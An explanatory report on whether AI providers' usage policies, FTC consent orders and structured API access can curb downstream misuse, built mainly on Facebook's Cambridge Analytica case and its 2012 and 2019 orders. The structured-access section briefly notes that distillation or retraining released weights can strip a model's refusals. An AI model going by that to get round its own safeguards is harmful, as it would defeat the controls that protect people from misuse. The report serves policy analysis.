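# Can usage policies and regulatory consent orders constrain downstream misuse through AI APIs?

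## What are usage policies, consent orders and structured access, and whom does each bind?

Usage policies and consent orders are two legal ways to control what outsiders do with a technology that a company has opened to them, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software use another company's data or AI model. A usage policy is an AI company's published list of forbidden and restricted uses, and it forms part of the company's contract with customers. A consent order is a binding settlement in which a company accepts duties that a regulator or court sets, usually without admitting fault. AI companies often combine these with structured access, which means letting customers use a model through a controlled interface instead of handing over the model itself.

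Usage policies and consent orders are both older than the AI industry. In their best-known test, Facebook's contract with app developers and its 2012 consent order did not keep users' data from the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

### From regulator to victim

In a hypothetical case, an AI company (the provider) sells access to its language model through an API, and a small software firm (the developer) builds a letter-writing app on it. A subscriber to the app (the end user) uses it to impersonate a bank in messages, and a retired teacher who receives one sends her savings to a stranger. This fraud is an example of downstream misuse, in which a developer, an end user or anyone they pass access to uses what the API supplies in a harmful or forbidden way. The regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law and shares enforcement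 of antitrust law.

The usage policy governs dealings between the AI company and the software firm, because they have a contract. The subscriber usually has no contract with the AI company. To reach the subscriber, the AI company can add a flow-down clause, which requires the software firm to impose the AI company's rules on its own users. The firm then has to write those rules into its own terms and enforce them. If it does neither, the AI company has a claim against the firm and probably none against a subscriber who commits fraud.

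Such a contract leaves much to the provider's discretion. The AI company may suspend a customer who breaks the policy or overlook the breach because the customer pays well, and it can usually change the policy when it likes. Data platforms have much the same freedom under their developer terms, the contract that developers must accept before they get access. *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) recounts the FTC's allegation that Facebook punished developers more or less severely according to the money it made from them. A provider can also rely on self-certification, which means accepting a developer's statement that it follows the rules, with no independent check.

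A consent order between the FTC and the AI company binds only the AI company, not the software firm, which never signed it. But the order can require the AI company to screen its developers, monitor how they use the API, or cut off those who break the policy. Facebook's 2019 order, for example, requires the company to monitor outside developers' compliance with its platform terms. Both of Facebook's orders also provided for an outside assessor to examine the company's own compliance.

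A consent order against one company does not bind its competitors either. *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission* (U.S. Code, 2019) lets the FTC seek penalties from outsiders who knowingly repeat a practice it has already condemned in an order against someone else, but it expressly excludes consent orders. A rival AI company could therefore keep doing what the first had promised to stop, and the FTC would have to file a new complaint against it. The FTC would also need a separate case against the software firm or the fraudster, though it may well have one.

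The retired teacher is not a party to any of these arrangements, and penalties for breaking a consent order go to the US Treasury rather than to her. After an administrative order, the FTC can sue for redress on consumers' behalf, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent (FTC, 2025). A provider whose fraud filter was merely poor would rarely meet that standard.

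### How an FTC order comes about

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

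Deception is probably the easier charge to bring against a provider, because it depends on the provider's own promises. An AI company that advertises fraud screening and does none has misled people, whatever its usage policy forbids. If it had promised nothing, the FTC would have to prove all three conditions of unfairness. The Congressional Research Service called the Act "largely a reactive statute" for this reason. In privacy cases, liability tends to follow when a company breaks a promise it chose to make, and the Act does not prescribe particular safeguards in advance.

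A case starts with an investigation, which the FTC generally keeps confidential. If the agency has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it may issue a complaint setting out its charges. A company that contests the charges goes before an administrative law judge, then the full Commission, and can then appeal to a federal court.

A company that settles signs a consent agreement, accepting the order and giving up its right to challenge it in court. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the agreement may state that the company signs for settlement purposes only. The FTC publishes the proposed order, normally for 30 days of public comment, and then decides whether to make it final. The process can be slow. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), complained about Facebook in December 2009, and the FTC adopted its final order in August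 2012, according to the chronology in EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*.

#### Penalties

A company that breaks section 5 for the first time normally pays no civil penalty, but the FTC can seek one if the company violates the resulting order. Each violation counts separately, and if the company keeps disobeying, each day counts as a new violation. The statute sets a maximum of $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have raised to $53,088 (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026), White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies not to raise penalties in 2026 because a government shutdown had left the statistics bureau without the October price data used in the formula.

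A federal court sets the actual penalty, and its size depends far more on how the court counts violations than on the rate. If an AI company neglected one duty under its order for a year and the court treated this as a single continuing failure, the maximum would be 365 × $53,088, or about $19.4 million, which would have little effect on a large AI company. If the court instead counted every affected person as a violation, the maximum for ten million people would be about $531 billion.

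Courts do not award sums like that. They consider the company's good or bad faith, the injury to the public, the company's ability to pay, and the need to take away its gains and uphold the FTC's authority. The three commissioners who defended the 2019 Facebook settlement cited a case in which the court awarded $168 million, against a theoretical maximum above $727 billion. The theoretical maximum is therefore a poor guide to the penalty a provider is likely to face, and a negotiated penalty can exceed what a judge would have imposed.

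#### How long an order lasts, and who can change it

An administrative order, which the FTC itself issues, usually lasts 20 years. Before 1995 such orders had no end date, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group that considers even 20 years too long. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that his staff were reviewing the 20-year term, without a timetable, and that "the order length should fit the crime and the risk of recurrence". Google, Meta, Snap, Uber and X are all under 20-year orders. Some recent orders are shorter. The legal blog Inside Privacy described a proposed order against the education software company Illuminate that would end after ten years.

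A company can also ask the FTC to end an order early. The FTC must reopen the order if the company satisfactorily shows that changes in law or fact require it, and has 120 days to rule on a request. In May 2026, X, formerly Twitter, asked the agency to set aside its 2022 order or let it lapse at the end of the year. According to the FTC's summary of the petition (2026), X argued, among other things, that the company the order addressed no longer exists and that everyone responsible for the failures has left. AI companies change their products and staff quickly, so an AI provider could make a similar argument within a few years of almost any order.

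The FTC can also ask a federal judge for an injunction, or agree on settlement terms that a judge then enters as a court order. The 20-year limit does not apply to court orders, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court. The FTC can reopen an administrative order itself, but it needs the judge's agreement to change the terms of a court order. It is not always clear whether the court or the FTC is in charge. A lawyer for Meta, Facebook's parent company, has told a federal judge in Washington that the court has exclusive jurisdiction over the company's $5 billion privacy settlement, as Law360 reported in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

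The answer has mattered more since June 2026, when the Supreme Court ended FTC commissioners' independence from the president in a ruling Law360 covered in *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*. The president may now have more direct influence over how strictly the FTC enforces an administrative order and how readily it grants a request for release.

### Structured access

Controls at the interface can stop a subscriber's request from reaching the model, which neither a usage policy nor a consent order can do by itself, since both are documents. In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) described this approach as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, intended to prevent harmful use and to prevent the user from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

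For the first purpose, the provider needs what Shevlane calls use controls. Some are in the software, such as a model that refuses certain requests. Others are procedural. For example, a provider that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses could leave the model as it is, vet its customers, and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. A trusted-access programme, which gives vetted customers capabilities that the provider withholds from others, is also a procedural control.

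The second purpose calls for controls on modification and reproduction. The basic control is keeping the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make it work, on the provider's own servers. Even then, a customer may try to acquire some of the model's abilities without its restrictions through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

In the invented case, the AI company could train its model not to pose as a bank, filter what passes through the API, or close the software firm's account. The first two measures affect the fraudulent subscriber directly, even though that subscriber has no contract with the AI company. Because the requests arrive under the software firm's account, the AI company may be unable to tell which user sent them. Closing the account would cut off every honest subscriber along with the fraudster.

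A company that releases its model's weights gives up nearly all of this control. It cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests and can pass the copy on.

Personal data has the same weakness, because a developer can copy the data a platform sends it, and the platform cannot recall the copies. But an AI provider that keeps its model behind an API can withdraw access at any time. This is the best reason to expect a usage policy for a model to work better than developer terms did for data. Withdrawing access prevents only future use, since the provider cannot recall messages the fraudster has already sent.

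Shevlane did not focus on legal methods such as licences, but thought companies could use them alongside technical ones. He also suggested governments could regulate decisions about access. A consent order is one way to do that, for one company at a time.

### What would count as success

The test for each instrument is whether it reduces misuse or only assigns blame afterwards. Five kinds of evidence bear on it.

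- Prevention means that misuse does not happen because the instrument stood in its way. The software firm fails a check and gets no access, say, or the model refuses to write the bank's message. A count of refusals is weak evidence, because the fraudster may have reworded the request or gone to another provider. A comparison of misuse with and without the control is much better.
- Detection is the share of actual misuse that the provider, an assessor or a regulator finds. To know the share, someone has to estimate the total independently. A provider that bans a thousand accounts may have caught nearly all the offenders or very few of them.
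- Speed of response is the time between the first misuse and the moment when the provider stops it. A ban after a week does little against a fraud that takes an afternoon.
- Deterrence means that people hold back because they expect punishment. It depends on the size of the penalty and on the chance of incurring it: if the FTC catches one violation in four, a penalty has to exceed four times the gain before breaking the order becomes a bad bet. A record fine is evidence of deterrence only if the company that paid it, or others in its position, then behaved differently.
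- Remedy is what victims get back, such as a refund or the deletion of their data. It can matter a great deal to them even where the instrument has not reduced misuse at all.

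## Why did Facebook's developer terms and its 2012 consent order fail to prevent misuse?

Facebook's developer terms had banned the sale of user data since at least 2012, the year of the consent order. In the best-known case of misuse, which began in 2014, an academic used a personality quiz to collect data on tens of millions of people and sold it to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook's API gave him data on people who had never seen the quiz, and Facebook did not investigate what he did with it until a newspaper asked. The order's assessor seems to have relied largely on Facebook's own description of its controls.

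### How an app got data on people who had never installed it

Facebook launched the first version of its Graph API, the interface through which apps requested user data, in April 2010. The *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), which the U.S. Department of Justice filed on the FTC's behalf, describes how the system worked. A person who installed an app saw a screen listing the data the app wanted. If they agreed, Facebook sent the developer their data and data about their friends, whom the developer never had to ask. About thirty kinds of friend data were available, including birthdays, photos, check-ins, work history, relationship details, and the public pages a friend had "liked".

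A friend could stop this, but only by changing the "Apps others use" setting, which was on a different page from the main privacy settings. By default, it allowed sharing of every category of information except religious and political views and whether the person was interested in men or women. Someone who used no apps had little reason to visit the page. Restricting posts to "Friends" made no difference, because a friend's app could still collect them. Very few users opted out.

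### From a quiz to a voter database

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, created his app for his own studies in November 2013 and accepted Facebook's developer terms, called the Platform Policy. The policy barred developers from selling user data or transferring it to anyone who meant to profit from it, according to the US securities regulator, which sued Facebook for misleading investors (SEC, 2019). Cambridge Analytica approached Kogan two months after he created the app. Other researchers at his university had found that page likes could predict personality, and the firm wanted to target voters by personality type in advertising it sold to political campaigns.

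Kogan's app was also attractive because it already existed when Facebook announced, in April 2014, a second version of the Graph API that would not supply friends' data. The limit applied immediately to new apps, but existing apps had a year to adjust. Commissioner Noah Phillips described what followed in *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's ruling against Cambridge Analytica. The firm was bankrupt and never answered the charges, so the FTC treated the facts as undisputed without testing them at a hearing.

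1. In June 2014 Kogan's new company agreed with an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica to collect Facebook data in 11 US states, give each person a personality score, and match the scores to voter records.
2. The survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans over the summer, and those who finished the survey and gave the app access to their Facebook data received a few dollars. Half of the participants at first refused that access. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then added a promise that the app would not download names or "any other identifiable information". It did collect each participant's Facebook user ID, which leads straight to a profile.
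3. For each of the roughly 270,000 people who agreed, Facebook also sent the names, birth dates, genders, cities and page likes of their friends.
4. Kogan used the participants' survey answers to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. He could then score the friends, who had answered no questions. He generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score.
5. He matched the scores to voter records and sent the results to Cambridge Analytica.

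Cambridge Analytica and its affiliate paid the project's costs of more than $500,000. Under a second agreement in January 2015, Kogan's company received £200,000 and supplied names, birthdays, locations, scores and selected likes for about 30 million people across all 50 states. The last transfers took place in May 2015.

The published totals differ because they count different things. The SEC alleged that the records of 30 million Americans went to Cambridge Analytica. Phillips put the number of friends whose data the app collected at 50 to 65 million. *Facebook Says Millions More Users Were Affected by the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (Segarra, 2018) reported Facebook's own figure of up to 87 million. Facebook called this its "best estimate of the maximum" and admitted it did not know precisely what data the app had shared, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have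 data on 87 million users, says Facebook*. If the total was 87 million, each installation exposed about 320 people on average.

### What Facebook did when it found out

The SEC alleged that in September 2015, Facebook's political advertising staff called Cambridge Analytica, an advertising client, "sketchy (to say the least)" and asked colleagues to investigate whether it was "scraping" user data, meaning collecting it automatically and without permission. But Facebook learned about the quiz data from *The Guardian*, which published its story on December 11, 2015.

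A Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica the same day. Within days, both confirmed that Kogan had given the company personality scores. The employee concluded that the transfer broke the Platform Policy and told both to delete the scores, and Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. Facebook also removed the app.

Facebook then relied on Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to certify that they had deleted the data. Kogan signed a certificate in June 2016 and Cambridge Analytica signed one in April 2017. Both certificates showed that Kogan had handed over names, birthdays and likes as well as scores, which contradicted what the two had told Facebook in December 2015. Facebook therefore had good reason to doubt their word on deletion, but it suspended them only in March 2018, after reports that some of the data survived. The FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica,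 LLC* (2019) alleged that other people or companies still had the data or models built from it.

Facebook detected the breach more than a year after the main collection, then took another 27 months to suspend those responsible. More than 30 employees knew of the transfer during that time, according to the SEC, yet in 2017 the company told reporters it had found no evidence of wrongdoing.

### What the 2012 order required

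The FTC had identified the friend-data problem before any of this happened. The first count of its 2012 complaint alleged that Facebook let users restrict their information to friends but still gave it to the apps those friends used. Another count alleged that Facebook checked the security of apps with its "Verified Apps" badge no more closely than that of other apps. Developers paid $375 for the badge, or $175 for students and nonprofits, and Facebook awarded it to about 254 apps. Facebook settled without admitting the charges.

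Three parts of the resulting order matter most here.

- Part I forbade Facebook to misrepresent how far users could control their information, how far it gave third parties access, or what it did to verify those parties' privacy protections.
- Part IV required a written "comprehensive privacy program", with controls against foreseeable risks such as unauthorised use or disclosure, and regular testing of those controls.
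- Part V required an independent professional to assess the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to certify that the controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy. The FTC approved the assessor and received the first report automatically, but it saw later ones only if it asked.

The 2012 consent order did not ban the sharing of friends' data. Facebook could have satisfied Part I by telling users clearly that their friends' apps could collect their information, and Kogan's app would have worked just as well. Part II required Facebook to get express consent before sharing data in ways that materially exceeded a user's privacy settings, but it exempted sharing initiated by another user if it stayed broadly within those settings. The government brought no charge under Part II in 2019.

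Of these provisions, only Part IV addressed what developers did with data after they received it, and only in general terms. Its specific requirement, that Facebook choose trustworthy service providers and bind them by contract, did not cover app developers, who used the data for their own purposes. The order left Facebook to decide how to control app developers.

### What the government alleged in 2019

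The U.S. Department of Justice sued Facebook in July 2019 for violating the 2012 order. Facebook settled the same day without admitting the allegations, and agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new duties (FTC, 2019). Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the account that follows, although much of it draws on Facebook's internal documents. The charges concerned how Facebook treated developers and informed users in general, and none concerned Kogan.

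Around the time Facebook settled the first case, it had a warning on its privacy page that people could share their friends' information with apps. It removed the warning about four months after the order took effect but kept sharing the data.

#### Screening

Facebook generally did not vet developers before giving them access. Developers accepted its terms by ticking a box. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but nobody at Facebook read the policy to see whether it met the company's rules. The terms allowed an app to request only the data it needed to run or to improve the user's experience, but Facebook routinely granted broad permissions without checking whether apps complied with that limit.

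Facebook knew that its system was leaking data. By August 2013 it had decided to end access to friends' data because, according to an internal document, users should not be able to "act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. In September an audit found that one app had made more than 450 million data requests, roughly 33 times its number of monthly users. This ratio alone does not prove misuse, since an app that shows friends' birthdays has to look up many people, but one employee remarked that Facebook was "giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". In October senior managers noted that developers were making over 800 billion requests a month and widely misusing their permissions for friends' data. Ordinary developers could still collect friends' data until April 2015, 20 months after Facebook had decided to stop them.

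#### Money

Facebook did little screening, so it depended on punishing developers who broke the rules. But it punished lucrative developers more slowly and less severely. In 2013, it considered cutting off data for developers who spent less than $250,000 on its mobile advertising, and asking the rest only to confirm that they needed the data. When it prepared to withdraw access to friends' data the following year, it again looked at which of the affected apps bought advertising, brought in revenue, or offered data in return.

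A policy like this is weakest against large customers, who can often do the most damage. But the complaint does not show how many violators kept their access because they paid well, and it contains no claim that Kogan was one of them.

#### Exceptions and missing records

Facebook told the public that apps could no longer collect friends' data after April 2015, but it privately let more than two dozen developers continue. They included gaming, retail and technology companies and dating app makers. Some kept access for months and others for years. A few had received access for a test that Facebook left running until June 2018.

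When Facebook began investigating developers in March 2018, it could not establish where most of the data had gone or how developers had used it, partly because it had no organised system for tracking what it released. This makes it impossible to calculate what share of misuse Facebook caught. Cambridge Analytica may have been an unusual case, or a typical one that a newspaper happened to find.

### Why the assessor missed it

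The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) assessed Facebook under the order. An early assessment found that the privacy programme met or exceeded the order's requirements, according to a report quoted in the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*. PwC's April 2017 assessment was also favourable. Under the order's timetable, it covered roughly February 2015 to February 2017, a period that included the last transfers to Cambridge Analytica, the *Guardian* article, and Kogan's certificate. According to CPO Magazine, 30 of the assessment's 54 pages described how PwC had tested Facebook's practices.

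The terms and the order failed partly because Facebook withheld information. The Justice Department alleged that the company never told its assessor that it treated valuable developers more leniently, and none of the assessments mentioned the practice. When Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook Failed* appeared, it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

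The assessment method would probably have missed a good deal anyway. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) examined the published assessments of Facebook and Google. Both companies had chosen a form of review called an attestation, in which managers state what controls the company has and choose the criteria for judging them, and the assessor looks for evidence that the statements are true. Gray quoted a security expert who said of similar certificates that the company "gets to design their own high-jump bar" and then jumps over it.

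It is also unclear what such a review should contain. Gray pointed out that when an assessor reports having "tested" a control, the assessor may only have asked employees whether it exists. The order required the assessor, PwC, to explain why Facebook's controls suited the company's size and the sensitivity of its data, but PwC mostly repeated the order's wording. Facebook claimed that its benchmark was a detailed set of privacy principles from the accounting profession, but Gray found no resemblance between those principles and the criteria in the assessment.

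She illustrated the alternative with passwords. A weak review confirms that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a proper audit tries to set a weak password. An auditor could have registered a trial Facebook app with a worthless privacy policy and requested data about users' friends, which Facebook would have supplied if the Justice Department's account is right.

Gray also found no sign that either company had mapped where personal data went, which she considered essential to any privacy audit. She had only heavily redacted reports, so some of the tests she thought missing may have been redacted. But the later allegation that Facebook could not trace its data supports her on this point. An assessor who asked for such a map would have discovered the problem years earlier.

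### Six years without a charge

According to EPIC's chronology, the FTC did not charge Facebook with violating the order between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints. EPIC's president had told Congress in 2008 that apps could see much of the information about a user's friends. In 2011 the group asked the FTC to make Facebook's assessments as public as possible, but the FTC adopted the order unchanged. The agency confirmed on March 26, 2018 that it was investigating Facebook, days after the Cambridge Analytica story became an international scandal.

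Gray gave several reasons why a case would have been difficult. The order required Facebook to have a programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, which is weaker than requiring it to protect privacy. The FTC would have had to prove in court that the programme was unreasonable, without a settled standard of reasonableness. It would also have had to hand the case to the Justice Department, which normally litigates penalties for breaking an FTC order.

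The FTC could have found out more despite these difficulties. It could demand the later assessments and require Facebook to answer questions about compliance within ten days. Facebook also had to keep, for five years, any document that called its compliance into question, which arguably included the September 2013 audit. The FTC was less passive with another company, Upromise, which it accused in 2017 of obtaining assessments narrower than its order required.

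### Facebook's defence

The day after announcing the suspensions, Facebook denied that the affair was a data breach. In *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* (2018), its deputy general counsel, Paul Grewal, argued that nobody had hacked its systems or stolen passwords. He said Kogan had obtained the data through the same channels as every other developer, from people who chose to use his app, and had then lied to Facebook and broken its rules. When the company found out, it removed the app and demanded proof that the data had been deleted. Grewal added that Facebook had since tightened its controls by requiring apps that wanted detailed data to justify the request in advance through a process called App Review, carrying out random audits, and monitoring the fastest-growing apps.

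Much of this is accurate. Kogan did break the terms, and the FTC brought its own case against him. By the time of the scandal, Facebook had closed the main route he used to get the data. Grewal's claim that "everyone involved gave their consent" is the weak point. The quiz-takers agreed after reading a false promise, and their friends were never asked. Grewal noted that the app received data only on friends whose settings allowed it, but that was the default setting, and the FTC had alleged in 2012 that Facebook misled users about that setting.

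When *The New York Times* revealed that phone makers such as Apple and Samsung had special access to users' and friends' data, Facebook also argued that these companies were service providers, which the order exempted from its definition of third parties, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. Facebook could not easily have made that argument about Kogan, who was working for himself and a paying client.

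Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was less defensive than his lawyers. He told reporters in April 2018 that "it's clear now that we didn't do enough," according to KQED's *Facebook Says Cambridge Analytica Data Grab May Be Much Bigger*.

### Terms, policing or the order?

Three weaknesses contributed to the failure, and fixing each would have had a different effect.

Facebook's terms clearly banned selling data, and Kogan did it anyway, so stricter wording on that point would have changed little. The terms were weak because they let apps collect data about users' friends. Without that data, Kogan would have had information on only about 270,000 people, who had all given some form of consent. Facebook had decided to end access to friends' data before he created his app, but it gave existing apps an extra year, and he did most of his collecting during that year. Ending the access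 at once would have prevented nearly all the harm, but it would also have broken many legitimate apps without notice.

**Facebook's enforcement.** Vetting at registration might not have stopped Kogan, because in November 2013 he was using the app for research. Facebook would have had to review the app again when he turned it to commercial use the next summer, or notice how much data it was collecting. Facebook had contractual rights to audit developers, but Gray cites a former insider who said he tried in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to use them, without success. An audit after the *Guardian* article could not have undone the transfer, but it could have established whether the data still existed. Facebook instead relied on the parties' own certificates.

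Only the first assessment required by the consent order, due in early 2013, came before Kogan's project. The second was due around April 2015, after he had collected the data and sold most of it. A better assessor could have prevented the misuse only by reporting in 2013 that Facebook did not screen its developers, and the FTC would then have had to act within about a year. This was possible because the FTC received the first report automatically. But assessments every two years are far too infrequent to catch an individual developer who can collect the data in one summer.

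Facebook's own decisions did the most damage, because it controlled the API and could have cut off access to the data at any time. The order contributed to the failure by giving Facebook little reason to do so. For six years the company could share the data, receive favourable assessments, and expect no penalty.

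## Did Facebook's stricter 2019 order work better?

Facebook's 2019 order was better designed than the 2012 order. It required the company to check on developers in specific ways, gave the FTC more information, and made it harder to satisfy the assessor with assurances. But there is little public evidence that developers misused less data as a result. By 2023 the FTC considered the order too weak, and its attempt to strengthen the terms was apparently still in litigation in late 2026.

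Facebook signed the settlement in July 2019. The order took effect only in April 2020, after a federal judge had approved it.

### What Facebook must check

Part VII.E of the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) gives Facebook four duties regarding outside companies that receive users' data for their own apps and websites.

- Facebook must make each developer certify every year that it complies with the platform terms. The developer must also state its purpose for each type of data and certify that the terms allow it.
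- Facebook must withhold any type of data for which the developer has not certified a purpose. A developer that fails to complete the certification loses access to everything, unless it corrects this within 30 days at most.
- Facebook must monitor compliance through continuing manual reviews and automated scans, and through audits or other tests at least once every 12 months.
- Facebook must punish violations solely according to their severity, nature and impact, the developer's malice or past violations, and the law.

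The rule on punishment responds to the allegation that Facebook was more lenient with developers who bought advertising. The 2019 order makes leniency in return for money a violation in itself. That should be easier to prove than what the government had to argue under the 2012 order, which was that such leniency made the whole privacy programme unreasonable.

The yearly certificate is a weaker safeguard, because Facebook had already relied on signed statements from Kogan and Cambridge Analytica. It would probably not have stopped Kogan, who started out doing research and had collected most of the data he sold before a second certificate would have been due. Catching a developer like him would depend on Facebook's own monitoring, and the order does not specify how many developers Facebook must audit or how thoroughly.

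The order does not ban the sharing of friends' data either. It still exempts sharing that another user initiates, as long as the sharing stays broadly within the friend's privacy settings. Facebook had ended such sharing with ordinary developers by 2015. It would now have to carry out a privacy review before resuming it, but the final decision would still be Facebook's.

### Who watches Facebook

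Facebook must tell the FTC and the assessor when a third party has, or probably has, obtained or used the data of 500 or more users in breach of the platform terms. The report is due within 30 days of Facebook confirming the incident, with updates every 30 days until Facebook has finished investigating and fixing the problem. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica confirmed the data transfer in December 2015. Under this rule, the FTC would have learned of it by late January 2016, about two years before the scandal broke.

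The 30-day reporting rule is probably the order's most useful improvement, but the 30 days start only when Facebook has "verified or otherwise confirmed" an incident, so a company that rarely investigates will have few incidents to report. It also does not require Facebook to tell the affected users.

The new rules for the assessor address several faults that Gray found in the earlier reviews. The assessor may not rely primarily on managers' assertions. In each report, the assessor must identify the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind the findings and explain why that evidence is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, which it allegedly failed to do under the 2012 order. Every report now goes to the FTC within ten days of completion, unless the agency directs otherwise.

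Facebook still chooses the assessor, but the FTC and a committee of independent directors must approve the choice. Facebook cannot dismiss the assessor unless a majority of that committee votes to do so. The assessor still completes a full assessment only every two years, but meets the committee each quarter, partly without managers in the room.

As chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg must also certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order. The FTC says a false certification could bring civil or criminal penalties. This gives him a personal reason to ask his staff about compliance that he did not have under the 2012 order.

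### Was $5 billion enough?

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. Facebook still made more than $18.5 billion in profit in 2019, according to the FTC.

The maximum penalty at the time was $42,530 per violation, so the settlement was equal to the maximum for about 118,000 violations:

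$5,000,000,000 ÷ $42,530 ≈ 117,600

Whether the penalty was large depends on how a court would have counted violations, which no court ever settled. If Facebook had neglected one duty every day for seven years, counting each day as a violation would have made the maximum penalty about $109 million. Counting one violation for each American with a Facebook account would have made it about $8.9 trillion. The United States (2019), in its request for the court's approval, put the number of those Americans at approximately 210 million, so the actual penalty came to about $24 for each of them.

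#### The case for settling and the dissents

Three of the five commissioners voted to settle. In explaining the deal, the FTC said it would "probably not" have won a larger penalty in court, because judges compare penalties with those in earlier cases. It also argued that the settlement would set a new benchmark for later privacy cases. A trial would also have delayed the new duties, and the FTC might have lost.

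Commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter dissented. Chopra objected that the settlement shielded executives from liability and did not change the business model that had encouraged the violations. Slaughter thought the penalty was too small to deter Facebook and would have preferred to sue both the company and Zuckerberg.

They had a point about the legal protection. The settlement resolved all claims that Facebook, its officers or its directors had violated the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, along with any other consumer-protection claims under the FTC Act that the agency knew of by then. It therefore protected Zuckerberg for past conduct, while also making him answerable for future certificates.

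Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020. PYMNTS reported that he acknowledged criticisms of it but wrote that they were "largely for Congress" and that he owed deference to the government's enforcement decisions.

#### A state court counts the violations

The majority's prediction about what a court would award looked safer in 2019 than it does now. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law about 43.9 million times, in a case about misleading statements on privacy, misinformation and hate speech. At the state's maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been nearly $219.5 billion. Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

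One state won five times as much as the federal government had accepted for the whole country. The FTC might not have been able to do the same, because New Mexico sued under a different law and over a wider range of statements, and a federal judge would not have had to follow the state's method. Meta plans to appeal, arguing that the penalty is unconstitutionally large and that the state never showed that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm.

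It is unclear how much even a $25 billion penalty deters a company of Meta's size. Schuettler (2026) reported in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* that Meta had brought in more than $200 billion the previous year, so the penalty was at most about an eighth of annual revenue. Meta's shares traded 2% higher after the announcement, though investors may have expected the appeal to succeed and were awaiting quarterly results that day.

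Neither penalty compensates users. The $5 billion went to the US Treasury, and New Mexico's constitution reserves such penalties for school construction and other capital projects. Users had to bring their own class action over the scandal, and Facebook settled it for $725 million in 2022, according to *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026).

### A test with planted email addresses

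The best independent evidence of how developers treated Facebook data comes mainly from before the new order took effect. *CanaryTrap* (Farooqi, Musa and colleagues, 2020) gave each of 1,024 Facebook apps a unique email address and monitored the inboxes for more than a year. If an address received email from a sender with no recognisable link to its app, the app had probably shared the address or lost control of it.

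In the main version of the experiment, the researchers changed the email address on a Facebook account before installing each app, so that every app received a different one. Facebook's defences against fake accounts limited how often they could do this, so they also tested a version that needed fewer addresses. They arranged the apps in a grid and used two Facebook accounts. The first account shared one address with all the apps in each row, and the second shared one with all the apps in each column, so the two addresses together identified the app. A grid of 32 rows and 32 columns would cover 1,024 apps with 64 addresses.

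The main version caught 16 apps. The grid caught nine of them and raised no false alarms. It missed most of the other seven because they behaved inconsistently, for instance by writing to only one of their two addresses.

Four of the 16 apps had a disclosed partner that sent messages related to the app's own service, which Facebook's terms allowed. Another five had a disclosed partner that sent unrelated messages, such as promotional offers. For the remaining seven, the researchers found no disclosed connection to the sender. The addresses shared with three of those seven apps received obvious spam or scams, including false claims that hackers had recorded the victim's browsing history. In two of those three cases, there were signs that criminals had broken into the developer's website, so the developer may have been careless rather than dishonest.

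Sixteen out of 1,024 is only 1.6%, but the true rate of misuse was probably higher. The researchers could detect misuse only if it led to an email, and only 332 of the apps sent any. Kogan's project would have escaped notice because it produced personality scores rather than emails. The researchers also found 47 advertisers that had uploaded one of the planted addresses to target advertisements. Nine of those advertisers had no recognisable link to any of the apps. Facebook did not show which address each advertiser had used, so the researchers could not trace the leak.

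#### Requests to delete data

In April 2019, Farooqi and colleagues sampled 100 apps that had emailed them and tried to ask each one to delete their data. They reached 87.

| Outcome | Apps |
|---|---|
| Received the request | 87 |
| Never replied | 42 |
| Confirmed deletion | 29 |
| Confirmed deletion, then sent more email | 13 |

Nearly half of the 29 confirmations therefore appear to have been false. The sample is small, and some developers may have deleted their main records but forgotten a mailing list. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt the yearly certificates that the new order requires, because they also depend on developers' honesty and record-keeping.

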